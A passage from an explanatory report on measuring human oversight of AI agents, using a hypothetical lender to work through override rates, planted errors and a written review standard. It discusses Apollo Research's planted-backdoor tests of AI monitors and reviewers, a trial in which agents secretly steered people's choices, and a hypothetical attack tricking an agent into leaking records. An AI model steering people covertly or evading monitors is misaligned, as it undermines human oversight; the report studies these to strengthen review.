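None of these experiments varied the penalty for delay, so there is very little evidence on its effect. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic report that Claude sessions at the company spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Someone who keeps an agent waiting has a reason to click "approve", but none of these studies measured how often people approve for that reason.

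### Review times and override rates

The lender can't assume that its loan officers resemble Pakistani doctors or software developers, so it has to measure its own reviewers. Review time is easiest to measure, but it is a poor indicator of whether people catch errors. In the third user study, participants using the ordinary display spent an average of 271 seconds on errors they caught and 252 seconds on errors they missed. With the new display, the averages were 230 seconds for caught errors and 234 seconds for missed ones.

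Review times are more informative when the lender compares them with the size of each file, rather than looking only at each reviewer's average. A reviewer who spends four minutes on every application, whether it contains three documents or thirty, probably isn't reading the documents.

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject. By itself it can't distinguish good review from bad, because a low rate could mean that reviewers miss errors or that the agent makes very few. The lender also needs to know the agent's error rate. It can then calculate an upper limit:

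share of errors caught ≤ override rate / error rate

If 5% of the week's 400 recommendations are wrong, there are 20 errors. Reviewers who override 1% change four recommendations, so they catch at most a fifth of the errors. If one of those four was sound, they catch three errors and introduce a new one.

An agent with an error rate of 0.5% would make two errors in 400 recommendations. Reviewers who overrode only two could have caught both errors, at half the override rate of the first case. A high override rate isn't reassuring by itself either. Reviewers who change 8% of recommendations might be changing mostly good ones, so someone has to check a sample of the overrides as well.

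To estimate the agent's error rate, the lender can have experienced staff decide a random sample of applications from the complete files, without seeing the agent's recommendations or the first reviewers' decisions. They then compare their decisions with the agent's original recommendations, because the final decisions would leave out errors that reviewers had already corrected. Where the two differ, someone has to decide which is right, since the experienced staff also make mistakes.

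Suppose they find 15 errors in 300 recommendations. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%. With an override rate of 1%, reviewers could have caught at most an eighth to a third of the errors. That range is imprecise, but it is enough to show the lender has a problem.

The lender should also count corrected reasons as overrides, or Webb's work on the workshop's file won't show up in the rate.

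### Hiding the recommendation

Ghanem recommends that reviewers record a judgment before they see the machine's recommendation, and that organisations track how often reviewers do this and how often their judgment differs from the recommendation. Ghanem cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance, but still lists the effect on reviewers' independence as a hypothesis.

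The lender could test the effect on its own staff. Suppose it hides the agent's recommendation in 200 randomly chosen applications and shows it in another 200. When the recommendation is hidden, reviewers choose a different outcome from the agent in 24 cases, or 12%. When it is shown, they override it in four, or 2%. Random selection makes the two groups similar, so seeing the recommendation probably changes what reviewers decide.

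This doesn't show that the influence is harmful. The agent may have been right in 16 of the 24 disagreements and the reviewers in eight. Hiding the recommendation would then have exposed eight of the agent's errors, compared with at most four in the other group, but it would also have produced 16 wrong decisions if nobody had reviewed the disagreements. It makes sense to show the recommendation afterwards and let reviewers reconsider, as Everett and colleagues did. The lender should record both answers and later check which was right. Having reviewers judge first achieves little if they usually abandon correct judgments when they see that the agent disagrees.

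### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real items to see whether reviewers catch it. For example, the lender could copy a closed application, change its identifying details, replace one figure in the agent's summary with a wrong one, and add the file to a reviewer's queue. Someone must record the error and make sure the software withdraws the file before anyone sends a letter or releases money.

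If reviewers catch 30 of 40 seeded errors, their catch rate is 75%. A different set of 40 could have given a somewhat different result by chance. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the underlying rate, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of errors and z is 1.96:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.75 and n = 40, the centre is 0.728 and the half-width is 0.130, so the interval runs from about 60% to 86%. The lender can conclude that its reviewers catch more than half of these errors, but not that they catch three-quarters. With 300 of 400 caught, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 79%.

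Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. If Webb catches nine of ten and a colleague catches six, their intervals are about 60% to 98% and 31% to 83%. This is too little evidence to rank them.

The lender also needs to include files without errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded error. Only her decisions on the sound files would show that she wasn't really reviewing.

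Different kinds of error test different depths of review. Suppose the 40 errors consisted of 20 misread figures, ten unopened documents and ten bad conclusions from correct figures, like the three faults in the workshop's case, and reviewers caught 18, seven and five of them respectively. The overall catch rate would be 75%, but reviewers would be doing well at level 3, where they compare figures with sources, and finding only half of the errors that require them to question a reason.

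The mix of errors can also make the result look better than it should. If 60% of the agent's real errors are bad conclusions and the other two types account for 20% each, the expected catch rate is:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62, or 62%

Even within one type, seeded errors may be easier to catch than real ones. A person who alters a figure may create an obvious inconsistency, while an agent's own mistake usually fits the rest of its summary. Ghanem proposes a ratio that can detect this. Adapted to the lender, it is:

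ρ = share of the agent's own errors missed / share of independently seeded errors missed

A ρ of 1 means that reviewers miss real and seeded errors equally often, and a higher value means that they miss real errors more often. Suppose staff decide 400 already reviewed applications afresh and find 20 real errors, nine of which the original reviewers missed. That is 45%, compared with 25% of the seeded errors, so ρ is 1.8 and the seeded test overstates how well reviewers catch real errors. With only 20 errors, the true share of real errors missed could be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. Narrowing this range would be expensive at an hour per file, but the same 400 files would also give the lender its error rate.

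Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests plausibly overstate detection, because reviewers may work more carefully if they know that some files are tests. Planting errors every week helps, because staff can't then save their attention for an annual test. Ten a week would raise the share of faulty files from 5% to about 7%. Ghanem recommends exposing reviewers to errors in this way because it keeps them checking. The catch rate is then a fair measure of review while the tests continue, but it may fall if the lender stops them.

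### Apollo Research's proposal for AI companies

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed similar measurements for the people who review agents' work inside AI companies. One is the share of planted flaws, such as a backdoor added to code, that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers catch. The flaws would be spread across all agent activity, including activity the monitors don't cover. A company would need separate figures for monitors and people to know which had failed.

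The researchers propose another test for major decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model. Agents would submit flawed proposals, and the company would report how many the responsible people rejected. The researchers worry that approvers tend to accept whatever an agent proposes. They cite an Anthropic trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in which each person's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how much the agents influenced people's choices, since people might often have chosen those options anyway.

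Under the proposal, companies would also measure the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to an adequate remedy. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments could treat a sudden increase in these times as a warning that reviewers are overwhelmed. Anthropic has reported that people almost always review flagged transcripts within a week of their creation, and within a few days early in a model's deployment, but that doesn't show how quickly anyone fixes the problems.

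Seeded tests have precedents in safety regulation. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens while they check real luggage, and measures how often they notice them. Clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose correct results they don't know alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. In both cases the testers know the right answer, as they do with a planted code flaw or a misread repayment. They know it less often with a proposal to release a model, because experienced people may disagree about whether the proposal is flawed.

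Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors by inserting failures of varying severity into records of real agent activity and measuring what the monitors missed. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the same kind for the human reviewers who come after the monitors.

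## Writing a review standard

A review standard is a written statement of the depth, scope and attribution an organisation expects for a class of decisions, worded so that two reviewers would apply it in the same way. Without one, an organisation that finds its reviewers catch 60% of errors can't say whether they fell short.

Most policies are too vague to serve as a review standard. If the hypothetical lender told its staff to "review each recommendation thoroughly", the account reader and the reason tester would both believe they had complied. The instruction "For each lending criterion, write whether the business meets it and which document shows this" leaves much less room for interpretation, and a reviewer who has read only the agent's summary can't honestly say which document shows it.

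### The drafting steps

The first step is to name the class of decision and the purpose of reviewing it. "Loan recommendations" is too broad a class, because a wrong decline mainly hurts the applicant and a wrong approval mainly costs the lender money. The lender therefore divides its 400 weekly recommendations into 100 declines, 60 approvals of large loans and 240 other approvals. It wants reviewers of declines to catch errors and to use discretion where the criteria lead to a poor decision. It wants reviewers of large approvals to catch misread figures before the money goes out. For the other approvals, it mostly wants to know how often the agent is wrong.

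In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times), Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, suggests that banks ask what risk each human checkpoint reduces. He accepts that a checkpoint may be needed for accountability even if people rarely intervene there.

Next, the lender rates each class for harm, reversibility, novelty and the agent's measured error rate. Novelty matters because an error rate measured on shops and cafés is poor evidence of how the agent will perform on a fish farm. If the lender hasn't tested the agent on a trade, it sends applications from that trade to a loan officer from the start.

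The lender calculates the depth and scope of review from these ratings. It then states what reviewers must know, which evidence they must open and what they may do. The evidence has to suit the purpose. Zhu and Cai point out that a person who approves an agent's high-level plan can't catch a wrong value that the agent later passes to a tool. They also want people to have meaningful alternatives. A loan officer who can only click "approve" or "reject" has no good choice when a document is missing, so she should also be able to send the case back or call the applicant.

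The last two steps are to fix what the record contains and how much work reviewers can take on.

Before adopting the draft, the lender should give two reviewers the same 20 files and compare which documents they opened and how they answered each question. Agreement on outcomes alone is weak evidence, because two careless reviewers will agree on most files if most are plain declines. Suppose one applicant has rented month by month from the same landlord for ten years. Webb considers these premises secure and her colleague doesn't. They disagree because the criterion is unclear, not because either is careless, so the credit policy manager has to rewrite it.

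### A rule for choosing depth

A simple rule is to review one level deeper when:

extra share of errors caught × error rate × loss per error > extra minutes × cost per minute

The left side is the average loss that deeper review prevents per case, and the right side is what it costs.

Suppose checking facts (level 3) takes the lender's staff 12 minutes on average and judging reasons (level 4) takes 25, including the written record. These times are shorter than the account reader's 15 minutes and the reason tester's hour because software now shows each document beside the figure taken from it and many files are simple. The bakery's file would still take an hour. Staff time costs $1 a minute. These figures are invented, as are the error rates, catch rates and losses below.

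Five percent of declines are wrong, and each wrong one causes a loss of $3,000. Level 3 catches 40% of them and level 4 catches 75%. Going from level 3 to level 4 is therefore worth:

0.35 × 0.05 × $3,000 = $52.50

The extra 13 minutes cost $13, so the lender should judge the reasons for its declines. Suppose forming an independent judgment first (level 5) took another 20 minutes and caught only five percentage points more. That would cost $20 and prevent $7.50 of loss, so the lender should stop at level 4.

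Only 1% of the large approvals are wrong, but each wrong one costs $15,000. Most of these errors are misread figures, so level 3 catches 60% of them and level 4 only 70%. Compared with no review, level 3 prevents $90 of loss per approval and costs $12. Level 4 prevents another $15 for another $13, so it only just passes. For the other approvals, with the same error and catch rates but a loss of $1,500 per error, level 3 fails because it would prevent $9 of loss for $12.

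The rule can mislead anyone who stops at the first level that fails. Reading the bicycle workshop's summary revealed nothing that a glance had missed, so moving from level 1 to level 2 would probably fail the test even where moving straight to level 3 would pass. It's safer to compare the current level with every deeper one.

The choice can also depend on whose losses count. Suppose $700 of the $3,000 is the lender's lost profit and the rest falls on the applicant. If the lender counts only its own share, level 4 costs $13 and prevents $12.25 in losses, so the lender stops at level 3, where nobody asks whether the bakery's refit explains its fall in takings.

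Even when it counts everybody's losses, the rule gives no weight to rights. If the law or the lender's own promise entitles an applicant to a human judgment, she is entitled to it even when it costs more than it saves. The rule also leaves out who suffers the errors. The total loss would be the same if all five wrong declines in a week fell on recent immigrants whose bank statements come from abroad. And because the rule measures harm in dollars, it gives the smallest businesses the least protection.

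The rule also works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose someone could trick the agent into leaking every applicant's bank records, at a cost of $50 million. After 3,000 files without a leak, the chance per file could still be as high as one in 1,000, so the average loss per file could be anything from almost nothing to $50,000. The lender should block such an action instead of trying to price it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for financial regulation, suggested in a June 2026 draft that a firm's board could prohibit some uses of AI, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. The lender should use the rule only to choose among the options that prohibitions and rights leave open.

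### Fitting the work into 3,600 minutes

The lender's two reviewers each have 30 hours a week for this work, or 3,600 minutes in total. Judging the reasons for all 400 recommendations would take 10,000 minutes, and checking only the facts would take 4,800. Sharing the time equally would give each file nine minutes, which is too little for either task.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time one item takes at the required depth, and C is the time reviewers have. If V × L exceeds C, some items go unreviewed or every review becomes shallower. Naito presents the formula as an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites evidence from patent offices. When promotion reduced examiners' hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

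Different classes can have different values of L. One plan that fits is:

| Work | Cases | Minutes each | Minutes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the reasons for declines | 100 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Check large approvals against sources | 60 | 12 | 720 |
| Check a sample of other approvals against sources | 30 of 240 | 12 | 360 |
| Total | 190 | | 3,580 |

When time is this short, each minute of review takes the reviewer away from other work that may be worth far more than $1 to the lender. The lender should therefore rank the options by loss prevented per minute. Checking the facts prevents $7.50 of loss per minute for large approvals and $5 for declines. Going on to judge the reasons for declines prevents about $4 per minute. These three options together take 3,220 minutes.

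That leaves 380 minutes. Under the rule, the best use of them would be to judge the reasons for 29 of the large approvals, which would prevent $435 of losses a week. Checking a sample of 30 of the other approvals prevents only $270. The lender chooses the sample anyway and accepts the additional $165 in weekly losses, because otherwise it would have no current evidence about 60% of the agent's recommendations and would have to guess the error rate used in the rule.

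The plan has only 20 spare minutes, which is less than one decline needs. If declines arrive at random and average 100 a week, there will be more than 100 in nearly half of all weeks. Files with planted errors also take time to review. The lender therefore needs a third trained officer for at least half a day a week, and a rule for what to do when there are still more files than the officers have time to review.

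Without such a rule, reviewers will cope by reading faster. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two systems that refer actions to a person, one five times a day and the other 500 times. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second system's reviewer is tired and ready to approve a harmful action that the first system's reviewer would have read carefully.

### The lender's standard in full

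This is version 1 of the review standard for small-business loan recommendations, in force from January 4, 2027. K. Brandt maintains it, and the head of lending is accountable for it.

1. Coverage. This standard covers every recommendation the lending agent makes. The agent may not close an application as incomplete, only ask the applicant for what is missing. It may not contact anyone else unless a loan officer approves the message first. Loan officers handle trades on which we have not tested the agent.
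2. Purpose. We review declines to catch errors and to depart from the criteria where they give a poor answer. We review large approvals to catch errors before we pay. We sample other approvals to measure how often the agent is wrong.
3. Declines. Before a decline takes effect, a reviewer compares our list of the applicant's files with the files the agent opened, and reads any it left out. For each lending criterion, she writes whether the business meets it and which document shows this. She then decides whether the evidence supports declining and whether anything in the file justifies an exception. If a missing fact could change the result, she asks the applicant. She corrects any false reason in the letter, even if the outcome stands.
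4. Approvals above $100,000. Before we release the money, a reviewer checks the amount, earnings, existing repayments, trading history and premises against the source documents. The amount on the application form determines whether this clause applies, whatever figure the agent reports. If she finds an error that affects a criterion, she follows clause 3.
5. Other approvals. Each week, software picks 30 at random. A reviewer makes the checks in clause 4 within ten working days, possibly after we have paid. If she finds an error, K. Brandt looks for the same error in similar files. The remaining approvals take effect without individual human review.
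6. Competence. Reviewers are loan officers who have passed a test on 40 files within the past year. To pass, they must catch at least 15 of 20 known errors and wrongly reject no more than two of 20 sound files.
7. Authority. A reviewer may change the outcome or the reasons, return the case, or stop the agent. She needs nobody's permission to disagree with it. We do not rank reviewers by speed or by how often they agree with the agent.
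8. Record. For declines, large approvals and changed recommendations, the reviewer records the agent's version, what she opened, what she did not check, and her reasons in her own words. For other sampled approvals, she records the version, the checks made and her name. For the rest, the log shows "not individually reviewed".
9. Workload. Two reviewers have 3,600 minutes a week. We plan for an average of 25 minutes under clause 3 and 12 under clauses 4 and 5, but no file has a time limit. If the work exceeds the time, a third trained officer takes cases. If that is not enough, sampled checks wait, up to their ten-day limit. After that, decisions wait and we tell the applicants. Nobody shortens a review, and no recommendation takes effect because a deadline has passed.
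10. Tests and changes. We plant known errors every week and add staff time for the extra files. K. Brandt revises this standard every six months, and also before we change the agent's model, tools or goal, and after any serious error that a reviewer missed.

The lender can then replace "All recommendations are reviewed by a human" with an accurate statement: "A loan officer judges the evidence and reasons before we decline any application, and checks the main facts against your documents before we approve a loan above $100,000. We approve most smaller loans on an AI system's recommendation without a human reviewing them first, and check a random sample of them afterwards."

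Under this standard, the bakery's reviewer sees two months without takings, has to decide whether the evidence supports declining, and can phone the owner if the file contains no builder's invoice. The workshop's reviewer finds the landlord's letter because she has to open everything the agent left out. Both reviewers could still make mistakes. A misread repayment that leads to a small approval has a one in eight chance of entering the sample, and the lender has chosen to accept that risk.

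### How published frameworks sort the work

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agents' actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. An agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own, takes medium-risk ones while keeping the operator informed, and waits for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. Software enforces the tiers, so an agent can't skip the approval step as it could if the tiers were only a written policy.

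The tiers determine whether a person approves an action, but not what she must check. According to that page, she should receive a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the execution history. In the workshop's case, all four could repeat the misread repayment. AWS's separate security guidance adds the relevant data sources to this list. She could find the error by opening them, but the guidance would not require her to.

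*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer, risk tier and period. It says an organisation should track how long requests wait, how many approvals reviewers give per hour, how long they look at each one, and how often they escalate, override and catch planted errors. If the workload exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

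The lender's ninth clause follows this closely. The framework gives no figure for a sustainable load, which is reasonable because files differ so much. Reviewers could easily meet a limit of "200 cases a week" by skimming, so the lender sets its limit in minutes at a stated depth, as in Naito's formula. The framework also recommends keeping some decisions for people so that they retain their skills. At the lender, these are the decisions on the fish farm and other untested trades.

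The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on October 7, 2026, setting out what it expects of all financial institutions. The guidelines take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Institutions should apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to risk. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that credit decisions need more stringent scrutiny, while basic policies are enough for uses like proofreading emails. A lender would therefore know that its decisions to refuse credit need strong controls, but would have to work out for itself what a reviewer should do. MAS plans to consult in 2027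 on further guidance for AI agents.

The other document, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), came out in July 2026. MAS developed it with financial institutions and technology companies. It puts a checkpoint between each of an agent's decisions and its execution. The agent must declare an action, and the system must authorise and assess it, before the action goes ahead. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

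SAFR has a checkpoint for every action, but it is meant to work at the speed of the agents, so it specifies when to call for human review. According to the software company Treblle, that choice depends on reversibility, financial materiality, severity of customer impact, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. The bakery's decline involves little money for the lender and looks like any other decline, so it would reach a person mainly because of its effect on the owner or because lending is regulated. A design that used only financial materiality and anomaly would probably let it through without human review.

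Fintech News Singapore describes SAFR as aimed at agents that act, for example by approving credit applications, rather than those that only make recommendations for people to review. The lender's agent mostly makes recommendations, but it acts when it emails a landlord. A checkpoint would help most before it sends the email.

The FSB's final guidance, published on October 15, 2026, recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should depend on the materiality and risk of the use, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. By these accounts, the FSB and MAS agree with AWS about sorting by risk. They differ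 mostly in which risks they list, and none offers a scale of depth like the lender's.

### Whether a detailed standard is worth having

A standard with ten clauses can turn into a form that people fill in without thinking. Reviewers may write "meets criterion, see bank statement" a hundred times a week, and new staff may learn to fill in the form before they learn to judge a loan. The best defence is to ask questions that reviewers can't answer from the agent's summary alone, and to plant errors that they can find only by doing the work. The lender's standard also asks whether anything justifies an exception, because a list of criteria can't anticipate every good reason to lend. Box-ticking is still a danger if managers count completed forms but never test what reviewers catch, and a longer form then only makes weak reviews look better.

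Detail also goes out of date. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. Pan makes a related complaint that agents act much faster than people change the policies governing them. The lender can reduce the problem by revising its standard after certain events as well as on set dates. The standard's questions about evidence and reasons should last for years, but its times and error rates may need changing after every update. This doesn't solve the problem of changes the lender doesn't know about. If a supplier replaces the model without notice, the lender can no longer rely on last month's 5% error rate, so it also needs a contract that requires notice.

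The cost of review is a more serious objection. Pan cites a finding by the consulting firm McKinsey that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. The lender's plan costs about $9 per application. On the invented figures it is still good value, because each week $3,580 of staff time prevents about $16,900 of losses. But if only 0.5% of declines were wrong, judging the reasons for a decline would cost $13 and prevent about $5 of loss on average.

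Review can make an accurate agent's decisions worse. The depth rule counts only the errors that reviewers fix, but reviewers also overturn some correct recommendations. Suppose they catch 75% of wrong declines and overturn 1% of correct ones. In 1,000 declines with an error rate of 5%, they fix about 38 errors and overturn about 10 correct declines. With an error rate of 0.5%, they fix about four and still overturn about 10. If a wrong decline and a wrong reversal do equal harm, review does more harm than good once fewer than about 1.3% of declines are wrong.

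So the objection holds for error checks on routine, reversible decisions by a well-tested agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise accepts relaxing approval requirements once agents demonstrate reliability. The lender should relax them only for the kinds of case in which it has measured the agent's reliability, and should keep sampling decisions afterwards. Naito also warns that the total number of failures can rise if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. Even if the agent is right 99.5% of the time, an applicant who wants to explain a refit still needs someone to talk to.

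Adding reviewers may not keep up with a growing load. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays the point at which it runs out by only 2.6 years. The argument is about institutions such as patent offices and academic journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submitting easy. It applies less to organisations that control their own caseload. A lender falls in between, because it can close its website to new applications but can't stop business owners from using AI to apply to twenty lenders at once.

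AI reviewers could do the first pass over all 400 files in minutes, and software should do the mechanical checks, such as listing unopened files. A second AI model could also read the 210 small approvals that nobody samples. Naito objects that a fallible verifier must itself be verified, but this is a weak reason to reject help with files that no one would otherwise read. If the model finds even a few real errors, the lender is better off, provided it has time to look at the flagged files.

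The stronger objection is that the second model, like any AI filter, may make the same mistakes as the agent. Reid and colleagues warn that AI judges may also tend to agree with the system they assess. Suppose half of the agent's errors come from one bank's statements, which both models misread. If the second model misses all of those and catches 80% of the rest, it catches only 40% overall. The lender can measure this by planting errors of both kinds.

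An AI first pass should therefore follow the same rule as the agent's own referrals, and only add cases to the human queue. Letting the first pass clear 70 of the 100 declines would save 1,750 minutes a week, but those 70 applicants would no longer get the human judgment that the lender has publicly promised. The lender should also hide the second model's opinion until the reviewer has written her own answers, so that she doesn't have a second recommendation to lean on.
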